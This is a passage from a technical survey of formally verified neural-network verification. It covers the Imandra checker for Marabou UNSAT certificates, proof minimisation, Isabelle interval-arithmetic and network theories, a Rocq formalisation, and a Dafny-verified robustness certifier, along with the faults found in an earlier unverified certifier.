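At an inner node, the induction uses the covering lemma from the previous section. Desmartin and colleagues proved this lemma position by position. They compare a solution with the new bounds at the positions of $z$, $h$ and $aux$, and the bounds are unchanged everywhere else. A split on a single variable is easier, since any value is either at most $k$ or at least $k$.

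In the inductive step, the function has accepted both subtrees, so neither case has a solution by the induction hypothesis, and the parent has none by the covering lemma. Imandra derived the induction scheme automatically from the function's definition, but Desmartin and colleagues had to supply supporting lemmas, such as one showing that the rows and bounds still have matching lengths after a split.

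### What exact checking cost

Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on two families of small networks. One predicts collisions between two vehicles on curved paths and has 137 ReLUs, and the other steers a robot and has 32. Marabou solved every query and produced 293 certificates for the first family and 213 for the second. It produced no certificate for some other queries, where preprocessing alone established UNSAT. The comparison excludes the 50 largest certificates, which were 5 MB or more. Both checkers accepted every certificate they were given.

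| | Collision avoidance | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates checked | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou, mean solving time | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| C++ checker, mean time | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker, mean time | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |
| Imandra checking ÷ solving | 4.56 | 4.76 |
| Solving plus Imandra checking ÷ solving | about 5.6 | about 5.8 |

The figures 4.56 and 4.76 are the checking time divided by the solving time, although the paper presents them as the slowdown of the overall verification process. A user has to solve the query before checking the certificate, so the two steps together take about 5.6 and 5.8 times as long as solving alone. In a conference talk in October 2025, Desmartin and colleagues correctly described the figure, about 4.7, as the ratio of checking time to verification time.

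The verified checker took roughly 8,000 times as long as the C++ checker on the first family and 900 times as long on the second. Desmartin and colleagues suspect this is mainly because the verified checker uses exact arithmetic, which is slower than floating point, and stores its data in lists. Lists are convenient for induction but slow to search, since the program must step through them to reach an element. The polynomials may well add to the slowdown from lists, because each bound becomes a list with one coefficient for every variable, nearly all zero. A query with $n$ variables therefore needs $2n$ lists of $n + 1$ numbers. The paper does not measure these effects separately.

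Timings of an earlier version of the checker give some idea of how much the data structure matters. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023) had not yet proved this version sound when they described it in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*. They timed it on five ACAS Xu certificates, once with lists and once with sparse vectors, which store entries in a search tree and can leave out the zeros. They also ran it in two modes, one that checks the bound-tightening lemmas and a faster one that accepts them without checking.

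| Checker | Lemmas | Time per certificate |
|---|---|---|
| C++ | checked | 2.6–15.1 s |
| Imandra, lists | trusted | 58–425 s |
| Imandra, lists | checked | 311–2,210 s |
| Imandra, sparse vectors | trusted | 11–50 s |
| Imandra, sparse vectors | checked | 1,639–12,276 s |

The checker ran faster with sparse vectors than with lists on all five certificates when it trusted the lemmas, but slower on all five when it checked them. This suggests that some code in the lemma check is inefficient, rather than that either structure is generally faster. With lists, full checking took about 150 times as long as in C++, and checking the lemmas took roughly four fifths of that time.

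### The lemmas are still outside the proof

Desmartin and colleagues disabled lemmas in Marabou for the 2025 test because they had written Imandra code to check lemmas but had not proved it sound. The checking function in their paper has a place for a list of lemmas at each node but does not use it. Ignoring the lemmas is safe, since a certificate that depends on one would fail at the leaf where the bound is missing. But the theorem therefore covers a weaker form of certificate than Marabou can produce.

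The restriction also affects the timings. Without lemmas the solver has to split more often, as it did on the small network, and Desmartin and colleagues describe lemmas as key to larger queries. With lemmas switched on, Marabou would probably solve many queries faster, but the checker would have to do the kind of work that took up most of its running time in 2023. We can therefore infer little about larger networks from the ratios of 4.56 and 4.76.

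The verified checker still does not seem to support the lemmas. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, November 2025) listed this support as future work, and no later publication appears to have added it.

### Why certificates grow so long

A search that splits on $k$ neurons can end with $2^k$ leaves, and each leaf needs its own vector. Better bounds reduce the number of splits in practice, but some certificates must probably still be very long, because deciding whether a ReLU network has a violating input is NP-complete. A violating input is itself a short proof of a SAT answer. If every UNSAT answer also had a certificate of polynomial length that a program could check in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists believe to be false. This argument applies to every certificate format.

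Much of the length that Marabou adds to its proofs in practice is avoidable, because Marabou stores each lemma as soon as it derives it, whether or not any leaf later needs it. The 2025 minimisation method finds the unnecessary lemmas in two steps.

The first step traces which lemmas the proof depends on. When the solver refutes a leaf, the method forms the weighted sum that the leaf's vector describes. The maximum of this sum uses the upper bounds of variables with positive coefficients and the lower bounds of variables with negative coefficients. If one of those bounds came from a lemma, the proof needs that lemma, and the method then checks the lemma's own vector the same way, considering only older lemmas. A lemma applies only within the part of the tree below the node where the solver derived it. Once the solver has finished that part, it can delete every lemma there that no vector used,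 which frees memory during the search.

The second step uses slack. A leaf's maximum only has to be negative, and it is often well below zero. At the active leaf of the small network, the lemma $h_1 \le 0$ gave a maximum of $-0.5$. Without it the bound reverts to $h_1 \le 1$ and the maximum rises by 1 to $+0.5$, so the lemma is needed. Had the maximum been $-2$, it would have risen only to $-1$, which is still a valid refutation, and the lemma could be removed. The method ranks a vector's lemmas by how much the maximum would rise without them, then removes them in order, starting with the smallest rise, as long as the maximum stays negative. A variant starts with the lemmas that depend on many others, because those others may then become unnecessary too.

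Isac and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks. The table shows mean results for the variant, with certificate size measured as the number of vectors.

| Benchmark | Size before | Size after | C++ checking before | C++ checking after | Change in solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66.4 s | 8.2 s | +8% |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 163,592 | 51,493 | 13.8 s | 2.8 s | +20% |
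| CORA (image classifiers) | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 s | 365 s | +10% |
| MaxLeaky (wine classifier) | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s | −1% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s | +7% |
| SafeNLP (text classifiers) | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s | +8% |

Certificates shrank by 37% to 82%, mostly because of dependency tracing, and checking time fell by roughly 30% to 88%. Solving took 7% to 20% longer on five of the benchmarks and was slightly faster on the sixth.

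The memory savings may matter more than the time savings. With a 16 GB limit, the original proof-producing Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries. With dependency tracing alone, it never ran out, and the number of UNSAT answers rose from 82 to 107, although 29 queries then reached the five-hour time limit.

On the CORA queries, the C++ checker took 1,633 seconds on average before minimisation, longer than the 1,278 seconds Marabou needed to solve them. In the Imandra test it needed only milliseconds, but those certificates were small and had no lemmas. The minimisation paper gives no times for the verified checker. If that checker were about 150 times slower than the C++ one, as it was in 2023, an average CORA certificate would take nearly three days to check in Imandra, or about 15 hours after minimisation. This is only a rough estimate, because the factor of 150 comes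 from five certificates for other networks.

### Proving a smaller network instead

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* proposes shrinking the network before the search begins. The method uses CORA to merge neurons with similar bounds. CORA removes the merged neurons and adds an interval to the next layer, wide enough to include everything they could have contributed. The resulting abstract network $\hat f$ returns a set of possible outputs that always includes the true output of $f$.

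An UNSAT certificate then has two parts. The first proves that the abstract network $\hat f$ cannot reach a bad output, and the second proves that if $\hat f$ cannot, neither can the original network $f$. Marabou can already produce the first part after a small change to the encoding, which replaces each interval with either a pair of inequalities or an extra input with its own bounds. The second part is new and has one proof step per layer.

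On the small network, one could remove $h_1$ and keep only its range, so that $y = h_2 + b$ with $b$ anywhere in $[0, 1]$. This shows that $y$ never reaches 2.5, but it is too coarse for the original question, because at $x = -1$ it allows $y = 2$, which the real network never produces. The method would reject this false counterexample, restore some of the detail and try again. To save time, it can first run any fast verifier on the abstract network and start producing certificates only after an UNSAT answer.

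The paper describes work in progress, with no implementation or measurements, so shorter certificates are expected but not yet demonstrated. The second part of the proof also depends on interval bounds for the merged neurons, so a verified checker for that part would need the interval lemmas from the previous section.

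## Isabelle: interval bounds and networks formalised

The verified proof for the small network depended on four lemmas about intervals. A formally verified verifier needs the same argument for any weights and any number of layers, and the general version is hardly longer. Most of the published Isabelle work instead covers how interval bounds behave for functions in general, how to define a network, and how to import a trained one.

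### Interval bounds for any layer

A layer maps a vector $x$ to $\sigma(Wx + b)$. Here $W$ is the matrix of weights, $b$ is the vector of added constants, and the activation function $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. Suppose every entry of $x$ lies between the corresponding entries of $l$ and $u$. To bound the output, first split $W$ into its positive and negative parts:

$$W^+_{ij} = \max(W_{ij}, 0), \qquad W^-_{ij} = \min(W_{ij}, 0), \qquad W = W^+ + W^-.$$

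The bounds on $Wx + b$ are then

$$l' = W^+ l + W^- u + b, \qquad u' = W^+ u + W^- l + b.$$

For the upper bound, each positive weight takes the upper end of its input, and each negative weight takes the lower end. These bounds contain every true value, by the scaling and addition lemmas:

$$W^+ l \le W^+ x \le W^+ u, \qquad W^- u \le W^- x \le W^- l.$$

Adding the two chains, and then $b$, gives $l' \le Wx + b \le u'$.

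If $\sigma$ never decreases, it preserves this order, so the layer's output lies between $\sigma(l')$ and $\sigma(u')$. This holds for the ReLU and for the sigmoid, $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, whose monotonicity *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function* (2025) proves in Isabelle. Some popular activation functions decrease on some intervals. For example, Swish, which multiplies $z$ by its sigmoid, falls from about $-0.14$ at $z = -3$ to about $-0.27$ at $z = -1$, then rises to 0 at $z = 0$. Evaluating it only at the ends of $[-3, 0]$ would therefore give a false lower bound, so a verifier needs a separate rule for it.

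Let $X_0$ be the input box, and let $X_k$ be the box that these formulas produce for layer $k$ from $X_{k-1}$. By induction, the output of the first $k$ layers lies in $X_k$ for every $x$ in $X_0$. The case $k = 0$ is trivial, and the argument above proves the step from each layer to the next. If the last box doesn't intersect the bad set $B$, the answer is UNSAT. The proof doesn't depend on the size of $W$ or the number of layers, so it covers every network of this form.

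For a single neuron in the first layer, the bounds on $Wx + b$ are exact, because the neuron reaches each of them at some corner of the input box. The bounds become loose in the next layer, where IBP treats the neurons as independent.

Some of the looseness is avoidable. Suppose the last layer of a classifier computes the scores $y_1 = h$ and $y_2 = h + 1$, where $h$ lies in $[0, 2]$. The intervals for the two scores, $[0, 2]$ and $[1, 3]$, overlap, so the verifier cannot determine from them which score is larger. But if it subtracts one row of weights from the other before computing bounds, it gets $y_1 - y_2 = -1$, so $y_2$ is larger. The same theorem covers this case, since the difference of two rows is also a row.

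The theorem does not limit how loose the bounds may be, so a verifier may still have to split the input, as it did on the small network.

### What the interval theories prove

Brucker and Stell published their interval analysis in the Archive of Formal Proofs, an online collection of Isabelle developments. They do not start from weight matrices. They consider a function $F$ on intervals that stands in for an ordinary function $f$, and define two conditions:

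- $F$ is an **interval extension** of $f$ if it agrees with $f$ on single points, so that $F([x, x]) = [f(x), f(x)]$.
- $F$ is **inclusion isotone** if $X \subseteq X'$ implies $F(X) \subseteq F(X')$.

The second is one of the two conditions for convergence mentioned earlier, and together with the first it also gives soundness. If $x$ lies in $X$, then $[x, x] \subseteq X$, so $[f(x), f(x)] = F([x, x]) \subseteq F(X)$. Hence $F(X)$ contains $f(x)$. The archive entry calls this result the fundamental theorem of interval analysis.

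Neither condition is enough alone. One of Brucker and Stell's definitions evaluates $f$ at the two ends of an interval and returns the interval between the results. This is an interval extension of any $f$, but for $f(x) = x^2$ it maps $[-1, 1]$ to $[1, 1]$, which does not contain $f(0) = 0$. They prove that it is inclusion isotone when $f$ is affine, that is, when $f(x) = ax + c$.

This approach helps because inclusion isotone functions can be combined. Brucker and Stell prove that addition, subtraction and multiplication of intervals are inclusion isotone, and that composing such functions or applying them along a list preserves the property. A network layer consists of these operations. Ordering the endpoints after each multiplication has the same effect as splitting $W$ into two parts, so the proof needs no separate argument about signs.

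Their basic rule for $1/X$ takes the reciprocals of the interval's two ends. This fails for $[-1, 1]$, where the rule gives $[-1, 1]$ but $1/0.5 = 2$ lies outside it. The theorem for division therefore assumes that the divisor's interval does not contain zero. ReLU networks involve no division, but the sigmoid does, so a proof about it has to show that its denominator's interval does not contain zero.

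*Formally Verified Interval Arithmetic and Its Application to Program Verification* (Brucker, Cameron-Burke and Stell, 2024) presents the convergence theorem as the main result of the interval work. In the archive entry, $F$ is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant $C$ such that $F(X)$ is never more than $C$ times as wide as $X$. One can use $C$ to estimate how many pieces a proof needs.

For the small network, $C = 2$, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ are each at most as wide as $x$ and $y$ is their sum. On a piece of width $w$, the output interval contains at least one true output, which is at most 1, so its upper end is at most $1 + 2w$. This is below 1.5 when $w < 0.25$, so nine equal pieces of $[-1, 1]$ are enough. This estimate is pessimistic, since two well-chosen pieces were enough. The number of boxes also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Nine pieces for each of ACAS Xu's five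 inputs would make 59,049 boxes. Depth increases the estimate further because the constants of successive layers multiply.

### Networks inside the logic

To apply these results, Isabelle needs a definition of a network. Brucker and Stell (2023), in *Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks for Classification in Isabelle/HOL*, gave the first version, with an importer for networks trained in Google's TensorFlow and an example that classifies digits. A fuller development entered the archive in November 2025. In its current form, Brucker and Stell (2026), in *Formalizing Neural Networks*, define feed-forward networks in three ways:

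| Model | Main use |
|---|---|
| Directed graph of neurons and weighted edges | staying close to textbook definitions |
| Layers stored as lists | execution, and proofs about a particular network |
| Layers stored as vectors and matrices | proofs about networks in general |

They prove that the two layer-based models are equivalent and that the graph model is as expressive as both. A developer can therefore prove a general theorem about matrices and carry it over to the lists that Isabelle evaluates.

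All three models use real numbers. The importer reads files exported from TensorFlow.js, the JavaScript version of TensorFlow. A text file describes the layers, and a binary file stores the weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. The importer is ordinary program code that runs before any proof starts, so no theorem guarantees that the resulting definitions match the files.

The archive's printed example, a network called Compass, shows why that matters. It has nine inputs, three hidden neurons, four outputs and 46 weights and constants. The imported definition contains the last layer's weights twice, once from the layer's configuration and once from the binary file. One weight is $-2.398796558380127$ in the first copy and $-2.3987966$ in the second. The shorter decimal is enough to identify the 32-bit number but is not equal to it. If the network models use the shorter one, as seems likely,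 the theorems concern a network that differs from the trained one by about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ in that weight. The difference will rarely change an answer, but the proof does not rule that out.

Brucker and Stell provide checks that would catch larger mistakes. A user can give Isabelle some test inputs with TensorFlow's outputs for them, and prove that the imported network's outputs agree within a tolerance. The tolerance allows for rounding in Python, since Isabelle's real numbers are exact. A weaker check requires only that the same output is largest. Each result is a theorem, but it covers only the chosen inputs, so these checks are tests of the import.

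Other definitions express properties of the network itself. One requires the largest output to exceed the second largest by at least some $\delta$ on every input in the domain, which would exclude ambiguous classifications. If the classifier is continuous and the domain is connected, such as a box, then moving within the domain from an input of one class to an input of another must pass through a tie. The property can therefore hold only if the class never changes across the domain or the domain has gaps.

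Another group of lemmas helps prove claims about inputs that differ from a reference input in at most one, two or three entries. These lemmas split the claim into one case for each choice of entries. Compass has 9 cases for single entries, 36 for pairs and 84 for triples, and each case has at most three unknown values.

The archive supplies small proof methods for evaluating a network on given numbers. One unfolds the definition of a layer. Another calls Isabelle's *approximation* method, which proves inequalities between real numbers by interval arithmetic. It tries precisions of 15, 30, 60 and 120 bits in turn and stops when one succeeds.

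Activation functions that contain $e^x$ are harder to evaluate, so Brucker and Stell also define versions that use a truncated Taylor series, such as $1 + x + x^2/2$. A proof about such a version may not hold for the original. Softmax, a common last step in classifiers, replaces each score $v$ by $e^v$ divided by the sum of all such terms, which never changes which score is largest. The quadratic version can change this. For scores of $-3$ and $0$, the exponentials are about 0.05 and 1, but the quadratic gives 2.5 and 1, so the classifier picks the wrong class. The quadratic is guaranteed to keep the order only while the scores stay above $-1$.

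### Proved for every network, or only for one

Stell's (2025) University of Exeter PhD thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning for High-Assurance Systems*, connects the interval theory to the network models. According to its abstract, it proves that network computations are inclusion isotone, are interval extensions and are Lipschitz continuous. The soundness argument requires the first two properties, and the third gives convergence.

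Stell offers three ways to verify a particular network. The first, the closed-form approach, evaluates the network symbolically to get an exact formula. For the small network, this formula would be $y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$. For Compass, it would be four affine expressions in nine variables, because both layers use the identity activation. The second approach computes interval bounds, and the third improves them by subdividing the input.

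The table separates the general theorems from results about particular networks.

| Statement | Covers |
|---|---|
| Interval addition, subtraction, multiplication and composition are inclusion isotone | all intervals |
| An inclusion isotone interval extension contains every true value | all real functions of one variable |
| The two layer models are equivalent | all networks that both can represent |
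| Network computations are inclusion isotone, interval extensions and Lipschitz continuous | networks in general, in Stell's thesis |
| Safety and correctness properties of trained networks | the imported examples |
| An exported program returns UNSAT only when the query is UNSAT | apparently not yet proved |

The archive entry states the fundamental theorem for one variable, but the same argument works for several. Brucker and Stell already prove the extra fact needed for several variables, that a list of numbers lies in a box exactly when the corresponding list of single-point intervals does.

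The last row is the statement that would make this a formally verified verifier. The published theories contain nearly everything needed, and the interval entry describes combining them as a route to a "correct-by-construction" tool. But no published Isabelle development seems to have combined them into a program with a theorem about its answers. Stell's publication list includes a further archive entry, *Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks*, as still to be submitted, and it does not appear to have been published yet.

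Even a finished tool would depend on its definitions. In the February 2026 version of the network theories, one definition should return the largest entry of a list and another the smallest, each with its position, but both have the same body, which sorts the list and takes the largest entry. Isabelle accepts this because a definition cannot be false, and it cannot check whether a definition does what its name suggests. The error is harmless unless a proof relies on the faulty definition. Trying to prove a lemma that the supposed smallest entry is no larger than any other would have exposed it.

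An Isabelle proof can also rely on another tool to verify the network. In *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks*, Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock use Isabelle and Marabou together to verify control software in which a ReLU network is one component. This approach suits properties that depend on the whole system. But if the proof accepts an UNSAT result from Marabou without checking it, the user has to trust the solver. A certificate with a verified checker would remove much of the need for that trust.

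### Three ways to run a verified function

A function defined in Isabelle is a mathematical object, and there are three main ways to compute its value.

The simplifier rewrites the expression one step at a time, using equations that Isabelle has already proved. Isabelle's kernel, the small core of the program, checks every inference. The resulting theorem therefore relies only on the kernel, but even multiplying two long numbers takes many steps.

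Normalisation by evaluation translates the equations into a program in the language ML. The program computes with symbolic expressions, and Isabelle translates its result back. This is much faster and still works when the expression contains variables. But the kernel doesn't check the individual steps, so the user has to trust the translation and the ML compiler.

Code generation turns the function into an ordinary program. Isabelle can run this program and accept the result as a theorem, or export it in Standard ML, OCaml, Haskell or Scala to run without Isabelle. Code generation is usually by far the fastest option.

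| | Speed | Trusted in addition to the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Simplifier | slowest | nothing |
| Normalisation by evaluation | intermediate | translation to ML, ML compiler and runtime |
| Generated code | fastest | code generator, compiler and runtime, and any hand-written replacements for Isabelle's types |

For an IBP verifier, the choice depends mainly on how often the verifier has to split. One pass over Compass needs only a few dozen multiplications for each set of bounds, which the simplifier can do. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights and constants, and a search may process many thousands of boxes, each with its own pass. That much arithmetic would probably rule out the simplifier, and perhaps normalisation as well.

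Generated code could also search for a set of boxes that proves the property, and the slower simplifier could then recompute the bounds on those boxes alone. The list of boxes would serve as a certificate, and the simplifier would not have to process the boxes that the search split further.

### Real numbers and machine numbers

By default, Isabelle's generated code represents a real number as a fraction of two integers of unlimited size. Arithmetic on fractions is exact, so the soundness theorem applies to the program's bounds without any allowance for rounding. However, the integers grow with each layer. Compass has weights with up to nine decimal places, so an output can have 18 or more after its two layers. With similar weights, the seven layers of an ACAS Xu network would produce more than 60 decimal places, whereas a 64-bit floating-point number holds about 16 significant digits. Fractions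 also can't represent most values of $e^x$, so the default code doesn't work for the sigmoid or softmax.

Isabelle's library contains a theory that replaces real numbers with machine floating point in generated code, together with a demonstration of why this is unsafe. By a standard theorem, $\cos(\pi/2) = 0$, but the machine computes about $6 \times 10^{-17}$, so evaluation "proves" that the cosine is not zero. These two results contradict each other, and a user can prove any statement in Isabelle from that contradiction.

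The sound alternative is to round outwards. If $[l, u]$ contains the true value, so does any interval that contains $[l, u]$. A verifier can therefore shorten its numbers after each operation, provided it always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Rounding to the nearest number is not safe. For example, a lower bound of $2/3$ becomes 0.67 to two decimal places, which excludes a true value of 0.668. Outward rounding adds one easy lemma to the proof, but it is harder to show that the machine's operations round in the stated direction. Isabelle developers can also compile verified code to fast floating-point programs, as a later section describes. In Lean, *TORCHLEAN* (2026) combines proofs over the reals with interval bounds in 32-bit arithmetic.

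Outward rounding accounts for rounding errors in the verifier's own arithmetic, but the theorem is still about a network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds too. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0 because $10^8 + 1$ is rounded to $10^8$. A network with such weights could satisfy a property in real arithmetic and violate it when deployed. Szász and colleagues demonstrated this kind of discrepancy.

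One remedy is to prove a slightly stronger property, that the real output stays below $1.5 - \delta$, where $\delta$ is the most the deployed output can differ from the real one. The deployed output then stays below 1.5. This requires a proof that $\delta$ holds for every allowed input and for the order in which the hardware adds its terms. The network theories allow outputs to be compared on test data, but such a comparison cannot prove a bound for every input.

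### Piecewise affine networks in Rocq

A comparable development in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, uses no interval bounds. In *Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq*, Aleksandrov and Völlinger (2023) represent a function as a list of regions, each with a matrix and a vector that give the function's values there. A ReLU has two regions, $z \le 0$ and $z \ge 0$, and the user must prove that the two formulas agree where the regions meet. Aleksandrov and Völlinger then define a transformation that turns a whole ReLU network into one such list, and prove that the result has the same value as the network wherever the list defines one. A separate proof has to show that the regions cover every input, since the theorem would hold trivially for an empty list. For the small network, the list has four regions: $x \le 0$ with $y = -x$, $x \ge 0$ with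 $y = x$, and the single point $x = 0$ twice. Rocq's procedure for linear arithmetic could then settle the query on each region. The method gives exact results, but it pairs every region of one neuron with every region of the next, so a layer of 50 ReLUs has $2^{50}$ regions, or about $10^{15}$. Aleksandrov and Völlinger report no running times and leave automated proofs about the transformed networks to future work. Their import route goes further than the Isabelle one in that the core of their converter from ONNX, a common exchange format for networks, has a proof of correctness.

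## A robustness certifier proved correct in Dafny

The Isabelle theories still lack a theorem about the output of an executable program. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) proves such a theorem for a robustness certifier written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in program verifier. A Dafny developer states what each function requires and guarantees, and an automated solver checks that the code meets those statements. Dafny then compiles the same code, so the proof covers the program as well as the algorithm.

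Tobler and colleagues cite an estimate that proving an implementation correct takes roughly ten times as much effort as writing it, so they chose a method that needs very little code. The method doesn't split cases or bound individual neurons, and it handles only robustness queries, with $\epsilon$ as a Euclidean distance. The certifier is sound but incomplete. It either certifies the output, which amounts to UNSAT, or declines to, which amounts to "unknown".

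### How far a margin can move

Let $y_j$ be the winning score and $y_i$ any other score. The class can change only if the margin $y_j - y_i$ falls to zero for some $i$. Suppose that moving the input by a distance $d$ never changes this margin by more than $L_{ij}\,d$. The number $L_{ij}$ is a margin Lipschitz bound, and the class is safe if

$$y_j - y_i > \epsilon\, L_{ij} \quad \text{for every } i \ne j.$$

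The bound comes from the weights. The operator norm $\lVert W \rVert$ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, so a layer with weights $W$ moves two inputs apart by at most that factor. A ReLU never moves two values further apart. In a network with $n$ layers, the last layer's contribution to the margin depends only on the difference between rows $j$ and $i$ of its matrix, which gives

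$$L_{ij} = \lVert W_n[j] - W_n[i] \rVert \cdot \prod_{k=1}^{n-1} \lVert W_k \rVert.$$

If we remove the output neuron from the small network, we can treat $h_1$ and $h_2$ as the scores of two classes. The first layer turns a change of $d$ in $x$ into the change $(d, -d)$, of length $\sqrt2\,d$. The difference of the two output rows is $(1, -1)$, also of length $\sqrt2$, so $L = 2$. At $x = 0.6$ the scores are 0.6 and 0, and the test succeeds for every $\epsilon$ below 0.3. The class cannot change until $x$ reaches 0, a distance of 0.6. $L$ is twice as large as it needs to be because, like IBP, it counts contributions from both neurons at once.

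This looseness multiplies over the layers of an ordinary network, and the certified radius may become too small to be useful. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) addresses this by estimating the Lipschitz bounds during training and rewarding the network for margins that exceed them. The bounds are fixed after training, so certifying an input takes one run of the network and a few comparisons. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a guarantee concerns stability, not correctness, so an input that the network misclassifies with high confidence can still be certified.

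### An estimate from below

An operator norm has no simple formula in general, so programs approximate it. Leino and colleagues used power iteration, which starts from a random vector, multiplies it repeatedly by $W^{\top}W$, and estimates the norm as the factor by which $W$ lengthens the result. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that $W$ lengthens most. The norm is the largest such factor over all vectors, so the estimate approaches it from below. Stopping early therefore gives an $L$ that is too small and a certified radius that is too large.

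Tobler and colleagues replaced power iteration with Gram iteration, a method Delattre and colleagues published in 2023 that approaches the norm from above. The table compares the two methods on a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.9, whose norm is exactly 1. Power iteration starts from $(1, 1)$.

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.951 | 1.345 |
| 1 | 0.962 | 1.134 |
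| 2 | 0.971 | 1.046 |
| 3 | 0.979 | 1.011 |
| 4 | 0.985 | 1.001 |

From the starting vector $(0, 1)$, power iteration would return 0.9 however long it ran. A random start makes that very unlikely, but slow convergence is still a problem. *How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?* (2025) constructs matrices in which one direction has factor 1 and all the others have a factor just below 1. For a network with 27 such layers and inputs of $2^{16}$ numbers, keeping the error in the overall bound within 10% takes about 1,000 steps per layer, and keeping it within 1% takes about 10,000.

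These matrices are artificial, but training may favour similar ones. It rewards a low estimate of the norm, which can occur because the norm is small or because power iteration underestimates it. To save time, Leino and colleagues used fewer power iteration steps for their CIFAR-10 networks than for MNIST, and fewer still for Tiny-ImageNet.

### Three faults in the code

Tobler and colleagues also found three faults in the implementation by Leino and colleagues, and showed how an attacker could use them.

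The first is in power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero, the code adds $10^{-9}$ to a vector's length before dividing by it. This is harmless for ordinary weights, but with very small weights the added number dominates, the vector shrinks at every step, and the estimate is too low. Tobler and colleagues took an MNIST network that classifies handwritten digits with 98.45% accuracy and has no special robustness. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the true Lipschitz constants essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and robust at $\epsilon = 1.58$, but an attack within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

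The second fault is in the final comparison, where the code finds the strongest competitor to the winning class. It should exclude only the winning class, but it excludes every class whose score equals the winner's. If all the scores are equal, no competitor remains and the output is certified at any radius. For a network that computes the scores $0.9x$ and $-0.9x$, this happens at $x = 0$, where the class changes. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs by gradient descent, and Tobler and colleagues found some for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

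The third is rounding. With weights of about $10^{-38}$, near the bottom of the 32-bit range, the computed Lipschitz bounds are 0, so every output passes at every radius. For the same toy network, the verified certifier computes a bound of about $7.3 \times 10^{-12}$, which is far larger than the true value of about $2.4 \times 10^{-38}$ but safe.

### What Dafny checked

Gram iteration replaces $W$ by $W^{\top}W$, then does the same to the result, and so on. Each step squares the operator norm. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is never smaller than the operator norm and is easy to compute. After $n$ steps, therefore,

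$$\lVert W \rVert = \lVert W_n \rVert^{1/2^n} \le \lVert W_n \rVert_F^{1/2^n}.$$

The inequality holds for every $n$, so stopping early costs precision and never soundness.

In exact arithmetic the entries would soon have an enormous number of digits. The program therefore divides each matrix by an upper bound on its Frobenius norm and truncates the entries to 16 decimal places. It keeps a bound on the truncation error and adds it back to the final result. Most square roots are irrational, so the program approximates them with Heron's method, which repeatedly replaces an estimate $r$ of $\sqrt{x}$ by $(r + x/r)/2$. If the estimate starts above the true root, it never falls below it. The program stops when a step changes $r$ by at most $10^{-11}$, which is why the bound for the tiny weights came out so large.

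Dafny compiles real numbers to exact fractions, as Isabelle does by default. Three guarantees make up the main proof:

- The Gram routine returns a number at least as large as the operator norm.
- The next routine multiplies these numbers together, from the last layer back to the first. Its loop invariant, a statement that Dafny must prove true before the loop and after every pass, is that the product so far is a valid margin bound for the layers already covered.
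- The certification routine returns "true" only if, for every network $N$ and input $v$ that fit the given scores and bounds, no input within $\epsilon$ of $v$ changes the class.

The last routine reads only the scores, the radius and the stored bounds, not the network or the input. The comparison that mishandled ties would have failed verification here, because equal scores cannot be proved robust.

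Tobler and colleagues give Dafny the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the two facts about norms behind Gram iteration as axioms, without proof. They also specify the square root and the operator norm only by their properties. All of this is textbook mathematics, so the main risk is writing an axiom down wrongly. Their definition of a network covers only fully connected layers and ReLUs, without biases (added constants). Biases would be easy to add, since they cancel when one subtracts the margins at two inputs.

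The proof does not cover training, but this does not affect soundness. Even if Leino and colleagues' code underestimates the norms during training, the verified program computes them again afterwards. As with a certificate, verified software checks the result of a difficult search done by unverified software.

### Results on three networks

Tobler and colleagues used Leino and colleagues' method to train one network per dataset, and ran the certifier on a laptop. Verified robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the certifier accepts.

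| | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 98.4% | 89.1% | 57.7% |
| Radius $\epsilon$ | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.141 |
| Certified robust | 95.74% | 83.65% | 46.12% |
| Verified robust accuracy | 95.40% | 79.54% | 35.95% |
| Time to compute the bounds | 17 min | about 20 min | 19 h |

Each image then takes about 8 milliseconds, including reading and printing, regardless of network size. On MNIST, the share of images certified is only 1.72 percentage points below the share that survived a set of attacks, so few images are left undecided. The small classifier above lost half its radius, which suggests that training a network for this test helps considerably.

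The unverified certifier accepts almost the same share of images, at most 0.3 percentage points more. Its faults therefore barely matter for honestly trained networks and unaltered inputs, but they do matter when the network or the input comes from someone with a reason to deceive.

The network is the weak point on CIFAR-10, where about a tenth of the test images are certified robust but misclassified. The best unverified result that Tobler and colleagues cite at this radius is 78.1%, achieved with more advanced networks that their proof does not cover. Their method is short enough to verify in full, down to the running code, but it suits only networks built and trained for it.

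### When the network rounds

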